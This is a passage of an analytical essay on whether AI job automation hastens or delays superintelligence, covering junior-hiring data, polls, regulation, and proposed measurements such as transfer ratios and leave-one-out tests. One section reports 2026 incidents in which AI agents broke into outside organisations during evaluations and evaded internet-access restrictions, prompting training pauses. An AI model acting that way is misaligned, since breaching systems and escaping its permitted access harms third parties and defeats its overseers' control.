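The main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring is remote work, which makes beginners harder to supervise and train. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high suitability for remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the study considered them together, the remote work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero. The timing also fits remote work. According to *Remote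 work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the junior share of hiring was already about five points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel et al., 2026) estimates that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates between 2017–19 and 2022–24.

The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because software developers and management consultants rank near the top on both measures, and electricians near the bottom. Peter Cappelli, a management professor, complained to Fortune (2026) that Lambert and Schindler measured remote work only indirectly and AI use even less directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the gap they found remains after they control for remote work. Both teams could be right, because Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025 and AI's effect may have grown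 since then.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates in US survey data for June to August 2026, after a new class had left university. A jump would be expected if AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether. Recent graduates' unemployment also did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate was not significantly higher than in earlier summers either.

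This conflicts with the payroll evidence less than it seems to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a shop is employed, though not in the exposed occupation. So AI could be changing which jobs young people get without yet changing how many have one.

Some evidence even suggests that AI increases entry-level hiring. A study of more than 21,000 US firms, described in NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), found that entry-level headcount grew by 12% over two years at the companies that invested most in AI. But fast-growing companies can afford more software and more staff, so AI may not have caused the hiring. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who on average expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of beginners.

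### Do worried workers want AI slowed?

Voters could turn against AI before economists agree on whether it is taking jobs, and even over layoffs it didn't cause. In a 2026 survey cited by NPR, 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field. Employers may encourage this belief. They tell Cappelli that AI is mainly an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts that he and his colleagues looked at companies that had blamed AI for layoffs and found that every one was under financial pressure.

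Americans are uneasy about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll, found that seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. Fewer people feel personally threatened. About 41% of workers were worried about losing work or hours to AI, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* (2026).

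It is less clear that fear for jobs makes people want AI to slow down. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports that people over 65 were the most likely to call the pace too fast, at 79%. Most of them have no job to lose, though they may worry about their grandchildren's jobs. In the same poll, three-quarters of people who were very worried about job loss were pessimistic about AI's future impact, compared with about a third of a less worried group. That could mean that fear of unemployment turns people against AI, or that people who dislike AI expect it to cause all kinds of harm, including job loss.

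The ranking of job loss also depends on the alternatives that pollsters offer:

- In late 2025, Anthropic asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their fears. Job loss came top at 64%, ahead of dependence on AI for thinking (56%) and misinformation (52%), according to a secondhand report by Coinlive.
- In a poll that also asked about data centres, 21% were most concerned about job loss, behind higher electricity costs (29%) and blackouts (24%), as RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports.

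These surveys compare job loss with other fairly ordinary harms. None of the figures separates fear of job loss from fear of a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, and someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast could have either in mind. The difference matters for legislation because a person who fears unemployment may be content if the government protects their income, whereas a person who fears catastrophe will want limits on the most capable models.

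### What would new laws restrain?

Rules about hiring and dismissal have little effect on AI laboratories. Since 2025, New York State has asked employers announcing mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for software that screens job applicants or helps decide whom to dismiss, but lawmakers have postponed them until December 2027. Neither measure limits what a laboratory can train. Stricter rules might reduce sales of automation products, but that would slow research only to the extent that laboratories depend on that revenue.

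*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes how a government might respond to mass job losses. It could slow AI adoption in some fields, create new kinds of work, match people to that work, or redistribute the gains from AI. Only slower adoption would restrain AI, and it would restrain AI's customers rather than its developers. Tawil recommends trials of retraining and of wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker has to take a lower-paid job. If such programmes worked, voters would have one less reason to demand limits on AI.

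Limits on data centres would affect the laboratories more, because experiments need computing power. If a laboratory's research computing would otherwise triple every year, as in the earlier revenue example, local bans that kept it 20% below that level permanently would delay it by about two and a half months (ln(1.25)/ln(3) ≈ 0.20 years). The delay would be shorter if the laboratory could build elsewhere, or switch chips from serving customers to research.

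Opposition to data centres is already strong. The Brighter Side of News reports that 49% of Americans oppose new ones in their area and 21% support them. Electricity seems to matter more to the public than employment on this issue. According to RealClearPolling, support falls to 12% if a data centre would add $50 to monthly energy bills. Job automation may still contribute to the opposition, because it increases demand for AI and therefore for data centres. Automation could then lead to limits on computing power even if nobody lost a job.

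Some politicians connect data centres with job losses. Senator Bernie Sanders, whose office warned that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, has also called for a moratorium on building data centres. If Congress imposed one to prevent job losses, that would match the argument for delay almost exactly.

Auditing frontier developers could be the most direct way to delay a dangerous model, because outsiders could object before its release. In September 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls and an outside auditor. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places binding safety duties on large developers. Both mainly concern dangerous AI, and neither is a response to unemployment.

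The argument for delay depends on three uncertain events happening in succession. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI eliminates enough jobs for voters to notice before superintelligence arrives, a 50% chance that voters then win new laws, and a 30% chance that those laws restrain frontier development. The chance of all three is 9%. If the laws would delay superintelligence by a year, the expected delay is about one month. These numbers are invented, and someone who put each probability at 80% would get about six months.

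### What interrupted training in 2026?

The clearest interruptions to frontier training in 2026 came from the laboratories themselves, after AI agents acted without authorisation. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In September it stopped a training run in which an agent had got around restrictions on its internet access, and announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and later paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

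Job losses had nothing to do with these decisions, so the pauses are poor evidence that automating jobs will lead to restraint. They do show that a laboratory can stop within days or weeks of a clear incident. Job losses are harder to attribute than a break-in, which has a date, a victim and an obvious culprit. A graduate who receives no offers can't tell whether the cause was AI, remote work or a cautious employer, and after years of study economists still disagree about whether AI is reducing employment among young people.

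Job automation might cause more incidents of this kind. A model that has learned to finish tasks may overstep its permissions to do so, as Surge AI's document-reading model did more often after training. If companies put millions of such agents to work, accidents could lead to restrictions sooner than unemployment does. But the July incidents happened during security tests rather than office work, so this is a guess.

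The events of 2026 also don't show how voters would react to mass unemployment, because it hasn't happened. Dario Amodei has said that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Losses on that scale would be a much harder test of governments' willingness to let AI development continue.

### Who would resist a slowdown?

Automation also creates opponents of limits on AI. A bank that has replaced its clerks with AI can't easily rehire them, so it will resist a law that makes the AI worse or more expensive. AI companies have revenue to protect, and governments may come to rely on AI for public services and economic growth. The influence of everyone who has reorganised their work around AI could therefore reduce any delay from public anger. That influence probably grows over time, which makes early limits easier to pass than later ones.

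Competition between countries also discourages governments from slowing AI down. According to Tawil, US policy is to speed up both the development and the adoption of AI. Some policymakers see this as necessary to beat China, which is spreading AI through its own industries. A politician who proposes to slow American laboratories has to explain why Chinese ones wouldn't catch up. A rule about dismissals is easier to defend because it does little to set the country back in a race to build the best model.

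Earlier waves of automation give little reason to expect a slowdown either. Wages and employment among British hand-weavers fell sharply in the nineteenth century as mechanised looms spread, putting many thousands of artisans out of work, but the looms stayed in use. Tawil notes that American governments have since failed to protect, retrain or compensate workers effectively when robots or foreign competition took their jobs. Voters may be more successful in resisting automation this time if AI threatens lawyers and consultants, who have more political influence than weavers did.

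### Would early automation give society time to adapt?

Another reason some people want AI widely used early is that schools, employers and legislatures can learn to live with it only once people are using it. Automating jobs now would give these institutions a head start before more powerful AI arrives. That longer lead time might be worth having even if superintelligence came a little sooner.

However, institutions may adapt far more slowly than AI improves. Narayanan thinks that reorganising work around AI will take decades and has barely begun, even in software engineering. He compares it to electrification, when factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors, and took about 40 years to redesign their factories to use electricity well. If adjusting to AI takes as long, the extra nine months of lead time in the earlier example would cover about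 2% of that period.

Narayanan thinks society can adapt gradually and that attempts to limit AI are premature. He doubts that AI able to improve itself would quickly lead to superintelligence, because much of what people expect from superintelligence depends on slow processes outside the laboratory. Medical treatments, for instance, need clinical trials that often last 10 to 15 years. Amodei, by contrast, thinks millions of people could lose their jobs before most institutions had begun to change.

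Both sides could cite evidence from early 2026. Expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a professional's on 83% of the GDPval tasks they compared. But according to Tawil, in March the best AI system tested on multi-day freelance projects matched the human standard in only about 4% of them. Newer models may have narrowed this gap, but the two sides also disagree about how quickly employers will change, which neither test measures.

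If society adapted well, voters would have less reason to demand limits on AI, so people can't count on both smooth adaptation and a backlash that delays superintelligence. Automation could also make adaptation harder. Rost and Stephany found that managers were more willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee for standardised tasks than for work requiring judgement. Beginners have traditionally learned judgement by doing standardised tasks. If companies stop hiring them, in ten years there may be too few experienced people to check the AI's work.

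## Which measurements would show which effect dominates?

Nobody can measure a public backlash that hasn't happened, but most of the other effects of job automation are measurable. Outside researchers could test some of them on openly available models, but for the rest they would need figures only the AI laboratories hold.

### Is job data a good substitute for research data?

Ritchie and colleagues left open whether office work is a good way to improve a model's programming or a very inefficient one. A transfer ratio would settle this:

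$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\text{gain from unrelated job data}}{\text{gain from data made for the benchmark}}$$

Both gains must be measured on the same benchmark, starting from the same model, with equal spending on data and computing. If $1 million of training on office tasks raised a model's score on AI research by one point, and $1 million of training on research tasks raised it by ten, the ratio would be 0.1.

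A ratio near 1 on AI research tasks would be evidence that job automation hastens superintelligence, because a laboratory that bought office tasks to improve its products would gain nearly as much research ability as one that spent the same amount on research tasks. A ratio near zero would suggest that office tasks mostly produce useful automation. The amount spent on each kind of task also matters. If laboratories spent ten times as much on office tasks as on research tasks, the two would add about equally to research ability even at a ratio of 0.1, assuming that gains grow in proportion to spending.

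The nearest existing case is the test in which Mehta and Chen ran their document and tool-use adapters on the business tasks of AutomationBench. The ratio depends on how we score the tasks:

| Measure | Gain, document adapter | Gain, tool-use adapter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 8.0 | 12.7 | 0.63 |
| Required checks met | 15.4 | 20.6 | 0.75 |
| Score that drops to zero if the model breaks a rule | 7.8 | 17.6 | 0.44 |

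The last ratio is the lowest because the document adapter made the model break more rules. Sampling error is also large. If the errors in the two gains are independent, the 95% interval for the 0.63 ratio runs from about 0.4 to 1.0.

This also wasn't a controlled comparison. Surge started from two versions of the model, whose token probabilities on a sample text differed by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The tool-use training allowed up to 200 turns per attempt, while the document training allowed only 20. Mehta and Chen don't report how many tasks each dataset contained or what it cost, so readers can't tell whether the budgets were similar. Surge also made the tool-use data for work like AutomationBench rather than for the benchmark itself. More closely matched data might have produced a larger gain and so a lower ratio.

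A ratio from a single training run, dividing its gain on distant work by its gain on its own kind of work, is weaker evidence. For Ritchie and colleagues, this is 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro divided by 17.5 on held-out office tasks, or 0.33. A point on one benchmark isn't equivalent to a point on another, so the ratio depends on how we measure the gains. It falls to 0.16 if we measure each gain relative to the starting score, and rises to 0.38 if we measure the share of failures that training removed. The same changes barely affect the AutomationBench ratio (0.69 and 0.62), since both adapters were scored on the same test and had similar starting scores. More importantly, the 5.8 and the 17.5 both come from training on office data, so their ratio can't show what training on software data would have achieved.

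A university group could run a proper version on an open model by renting a training service, as Surge did, and buying two equally priced datasets. It should choose the benchmark before training and limit how much each model writes during the test. On the main benchmarks for which Surge kept records, its trained models used between 1.2 and 2.1 times as many tokens per attempt as the originals, so longer attempts may explain part of the gains. The group should also start with a strong model that has already trained in many environments, because a leading laboratory would be adding job data to a model like that.

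### Does job training improve AI research?

Programming is only part of AI research, so the most informative benchmark for the ratio would consist of research tasks. Neither Surge study included such a benchmark or any test on unfamiliar puzzles.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) mention three suitable tests in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a proposal for tracking how much AI research AI does. MLE-bench uses machine learning competitions, PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce research papers from scratch, and RE-Bench compares agents with human experts at research engineering. Chan and colleagues warn that existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect the choice of what to investigate. But they also cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.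 If a model got better at such predictions after practising invoices, that would be good evidence that it had learned something general, because invoices have no obvious connection with judging research ideas.

To test whether job training helps a model with unfamiliar problems, researchers could use Besiroglu's criterion of a new computer game. They could commission several small games with unpublished rules and compare how far the model gets before and after the training.

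If training a model on particular jobs improved only its office work, that would support the view that such training mostly produces useful automation, while clear gains on research and new games would support the opposite view. But small tests could easily miss a real effect. Suppose a model passes about 30% of the 75 tasks in a benchmark. With one attempt at each task, the standard error of the difference between the original and trained versions is about 7.5 percentage points, so researchers would probably not detect a true gain of five points. They would need many attempts at each task and preferably several benchmarks.

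Benchmark tasks are also more clearly defined than real research. A laboratory could test the models on real work by randomly giving each researcher either the original model or the job-trained version for a few weeks, without saying which, and comparing how much work the two groups finished. Chan and colleagues think trials with human researchers are worthwhile but expensive, since they require skilled participants.

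### What happens if a laboratory leaves job data out?

A laboratory that wants to know what its job data contributes could repeat the training without it. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), a study of training models to reason, researchers call the difference the leave-one-out impact:

$$\Delta_i = \text{score with all the data} - \text{score with all the data except } i$$

A positive value means that data of type *i* helped. A negative value means the model did better without it.

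Several teams have run such tests on small models, though not with simulated jobs. *SCOPE* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on long answers, summaries, planning and writing. Leaving out the writing tasks lowered its score on Arena-Hard, a test of responses to difficult user requests, by 8.1 points. Leaving out planning mainly affected its score on a research-planning benchmark, which fell by 2.9 points. So practising planning seems to have helped a little with planning research.

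In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without general tasks scored 13.3% lower on Arena-Hard than a model of the same size trained with them, but about the same on reasoning tests, including mathematics and difficult science questions. This is roughly the pattern to expect if job data makes AI more useful without bringing superintelligence much closer.

It is hard to guess in advance which data matters. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), a study of command-line work, found that leaving out any one field did only modest damage on average. The largest losses came from leaving out games (2.50 points) and security (2.15 points). A funder who judged the data by its subject would probably have dismissed the games as irrelevant.

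Removing data also makes the training set smaller, which can make the results misleading. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) reports tests that each removed 1,000 examples of a different field from a set of 10,000. Performance fell every time, but removing any 1,000 examples might have lowered it. A laboratory should therefore replace the removed data with an equal amount of whatever data it would have bought instead, so that the result reflects the difference the job data makes.

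A leave-one-out test can also make useful data look worthless when a model can learn the same thing from other data. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports an example, though it tests introspection rather than job skills. A model trained on all the data scored 14.4% on the test, and one trained without the code scored 14.2%, but a model trained only on the code scored 8.3%. The code apparently contributed something that the other data could also supply.

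The same thing could happen with job data. Suppose a model scores 40 when trained without any job data, and 50 when trained with accounting tasks, legal tasks or both. Removing either set of tasks alone wouldn't change the score, but removing both would lower it by ten points. An investor in an accounting data company needs to know the effect of removing only the accounting tasks, while a government considering limits on all job data needs to know the effect of removing both sets.

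Laboratories could convert the loss into an estimate of time. Suppose leading models gain 12 points a year on a capability index, and a laboratory's model scores one point lower when the laboratory replaces its job data with the best available alternative. The job data was then worth about a month of progress. A loss near zero would mean that the data contributed little or was easy to replace.

Only the laboratories can run this test on their own leading models. To save money, they could start each version from the same pre-trained model and repeat only the post-training. They probably do something similar already when deciding which data to buy, but have little reason to publish the results. Outsiders can run the test on models such as OLMo, whose training data is public, although a result on a smaller model may not hold for a larger one. Researchers should train each version several times,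 because two runs on identical data can produce different scores.

### Does skill at a job rise with general capability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) devised a way to check whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. Their method would also work for job benchmarks, and most of the scores it needs are public.

They start with the scores of many models on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and rescale them so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Each model's total on that combination is its capabilities score. Among 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation across all the benchmarks.

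The next step is to rank the models by capabilities score and by the benchmark in question, and calculate how well the two rankings agree. For *n* models without ties, Spearman's correlation is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the five most capable models, in order, rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth at processing invoices. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

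A low correlation between skill at job tasks and general capability would favour mostly useful automation, because it would suggest that developers can make AI better at invoices without making it more capable in general. A high correlation across models couldn't show that job data caused general capability to rise, because developers with more money may buy both more computing power and more job data. The general factor in AI scores is hard to interpret for the same reason. Ren and colleagues found that scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, had a 78.7% correlation with capability and a 79.8% correlation with the computing power used in training.

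We can avoid much of this problem by comparing two versions of one model. Ren and colleagues give a similar example with the Brier score, which measures how close a model's stated probabilities are to the truth. The score may be a good way to compare methods of improving those probabilities on a single model. But across different language models, its correlation with accuracy is 95.5%, so it mainly shows which model answers more questions correctly.

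Researchers could therefore still use the capabilities score, but to measure how much training on a particular job improves general ability. They would train one model on invoices, test it before and after on invoice work and on the same capability benchmarks, and calculate both capabilities scores with the same weights. If the invoice score rose sharply and the capabilities score barely changed, the training was narrow. If both rose by more than they did after the same amount of extra training on other data, the job data would account for some of the gain. The capabilities score would need to be updated to include long tasks, because Ren and colleagues built it mostly from short questions, whereas much of the reported benefit of job training is in long tasks.

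### What would laboratories have to disclose?

Experiments on models can't show whether automation products take chips and staff away from research or pay for more of them. That requires the laboratories' own records. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automated AI research, several of which would help:

| What the laboratory discloses | What it would help to show | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
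| Computing power by use, including training, experiments, AI for staff and serving customers | Whether products pay for research or displace it | Companies may classify the same work differently |
| Number of researchers by team, excluding staff who build products | Whether automation draws people away from research | Hiring also depends on funding and the job market |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up each task | How strong research feedback is | People misjudge their own productivity |
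| Researchers' use of time, recorded by software | Which work AI is taking over | Time spent is a poor guide to results |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Whether AI is replacing researchers | Chip prices and larger training runs also change it |

Amounts are more useful than shares for measuring whether automation diverts staff from research. Suppose a laboratory has 100 technical staff, of whom 70 do research, and revenue from automation lets it grow to 200, of whom 120 do research. The number of researchers has risen by 71%, although their share of staff has fallen from 70% to 60%, which on its own would suggest diversion. To estimate diversion, we would also need to know how many researchers the laboratory would have hired without the automation business. The best evidence would probably be its earlier budgets and hiring plans.

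The public data has large gaps. Cunningham and colleagues needed similar figures to model how AI could speed up its own development, but found no data on how much of the laboratories' research spending goes on running AI models for research. They had an estimate that headcount at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, but it doesn't separate researchers from other staff.

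To measure research speed-up in more detail, Epoch AI suggests asking AI researchers how much AI helps with each task on its list. Laboratories could also sort their records of internal AI use by task, such as writing experiment code or choosing the next experiment. A growing speed-up in choosing experiments would matter more. But Amdahl's law could make the figures misleading. Chan and colleagues point out that if AI took over the last task still done by people, progress could accelerate sharply with little change in the figures.

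Companies may refuse to publish some of these measurements. Chan and colleagues consider data on how a company divides its computing power highly sensitive, because competitors could learn a lot from it. They suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, which might publish only industry totals. They also worry that a company that fears intervention could understate how much it has automated. An outside organisation could reduce that risk by collecting the data itself, using the same method at every laboratory.

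None of the 14 measures is spending on training data by occupation, so a regulator interested in job automation would have to ask for it separately. That spending is one of several things that only the laboratories can know fully. They alone have complete records of:

- which job data went into their main models, and what they paid for it
- how those models performed when they left some of it out
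- how they divided chips and staff between products and research
- how long research projects took before and after staff began using a new model
- what they would have bought or built if the job data hadn't been available

Even the laboratories can only estimate the last of these, though their purchasing records and rejected offers would help.

### What could pauses and sudden changes reveal?

If a laboratory stops training new models but keeps selling its existing ones, as OpenAI did briefly in 2026, observers can see how much the everyday benefits of AI depend on continued progress. If customers' use of the unchanged models kept growing, that would suggest businesses can automate much more without better AI. If use stopped growing, useful automation and frontier progress would look harder to separate.

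The laboratory could learn more from its own records. If it pauses training for eight weeks but releases its next model only three weeks late, other research presumably made up for the other five. The laboratory could also check whether the idle chips went to customers or to experiments, which would show how much the two compete for chips.

The pauses of 2026 were too short and messy to show much. Revenue can easily vary from quarter to quarter by more than the effect of two weeks of training. The laboratories also paused after security incidents, and the incidents themselves may have put off customers or led managers to restrict how staff used AI.

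A change in the supply of job data would be a more direct test. Google's hiring of Mechanize's staff could provide such a test if rival laboratories lose access to the company's environments. Suppose Google and its rivals had both been gaining three points a quarter on the kind of software task that Mechanize built. If Google then gained four while its rivals still gained three, and their progress on other tasks stayed equal, Mechanize might be responsible for the extra point. We could then check whether Google also pulled ahead in AI research. However, many other differences between the laboratories could produce the same gap, and these would be hard to rule out with only a few leading laboratories, each releasing only a few models a year.

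Chip deliveries that arrive earlier or later than planned could show whether AI products divert computing capacity from research. When the timing of a large batch changes, a laboratory has to decide quickly how to divide the gain or loss in capacity between customers and researchers. If late deliveries mainly reduced research while customers kept their service, products would be competing with research in the short run. A year or more of records would show whether product revenue later paid for enough capacity to replace what research had lost.

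### Combining the results

No single test can show which effect is larger, because training on job data might not improve a model's research ability at all and still bring in money for research. This table combines the main results. The second column refers to the leave-one-out test in which the laboratory substitutes the best alternative data.

| Does job data improve AI research skills? | Does replacing the job data set the laboratory back? | Do automation products leave research with more chips and staff? | Conclusion |
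|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Job automation hastens superintelligence through both skills and money |
| Yes | No | Yes | It hastens superintelligence mainly through money, and the laboratory could manage without the job data |
| No | No | Yes | The training mostly produces useful automation, but the revenue still hastens superintelligence |
| No | No | No | Job automation probably delays superintelligence by diverting resources |
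| Yes | Yes | No | The effects oppose each other, so the answer depends on how many months each is worth |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | The tests conflict, perhaps because the job data improves skills that the research tests miss |

Research feedback affects how much weight the first two columns deserve. A small improvement in AI's research skills could save weeks if AI does most of a laboratory's research, but would hardly change the pace if AI does little of it. The table leaves out public response, which would have to be large to reverse the conclusion in the first row.

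Few people deciding about a particular project will have all these results. A funder, employee or regulator could still make a rough judgement as follows:

1. Find out whether the buyer will use the data for a separate adapter or for a leading general model.
2. Estimate how soon someone else would supply the same thing, which roughly caps the project's effect.
3. Look for a transfer ratio on AI research tasks, measured at equal cost on a strong model. If there isn't one, run a small test before the project grows.
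4. Work out how many chips and researchers the project will take from more general AI, and how many its revenue could pay for.
5. Turn the answers into a low and a high estimate of the effect on superintelligence, in days or months.
6. Compare that range with how much sooner people will get the automated service, and decide in advance what evidence would be enough to stop the project.

For a payroll data company with a rival four months behind, the range might be zero to a few days, while customers might get automated payroll up to four months sooner. The upper estimate would be much higher for a company years ahead of its rivals in teaching AI to choose experiments.

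A funder can require the transfer test before giving money. Employees are less likely to see a customer's budget, but they know what the tasks contain and may notice if customers start asking for AI research tasks instead of payroll tasks. A regulator with the right legal powers could require the laboratories to report their spending on chips, staff and data.
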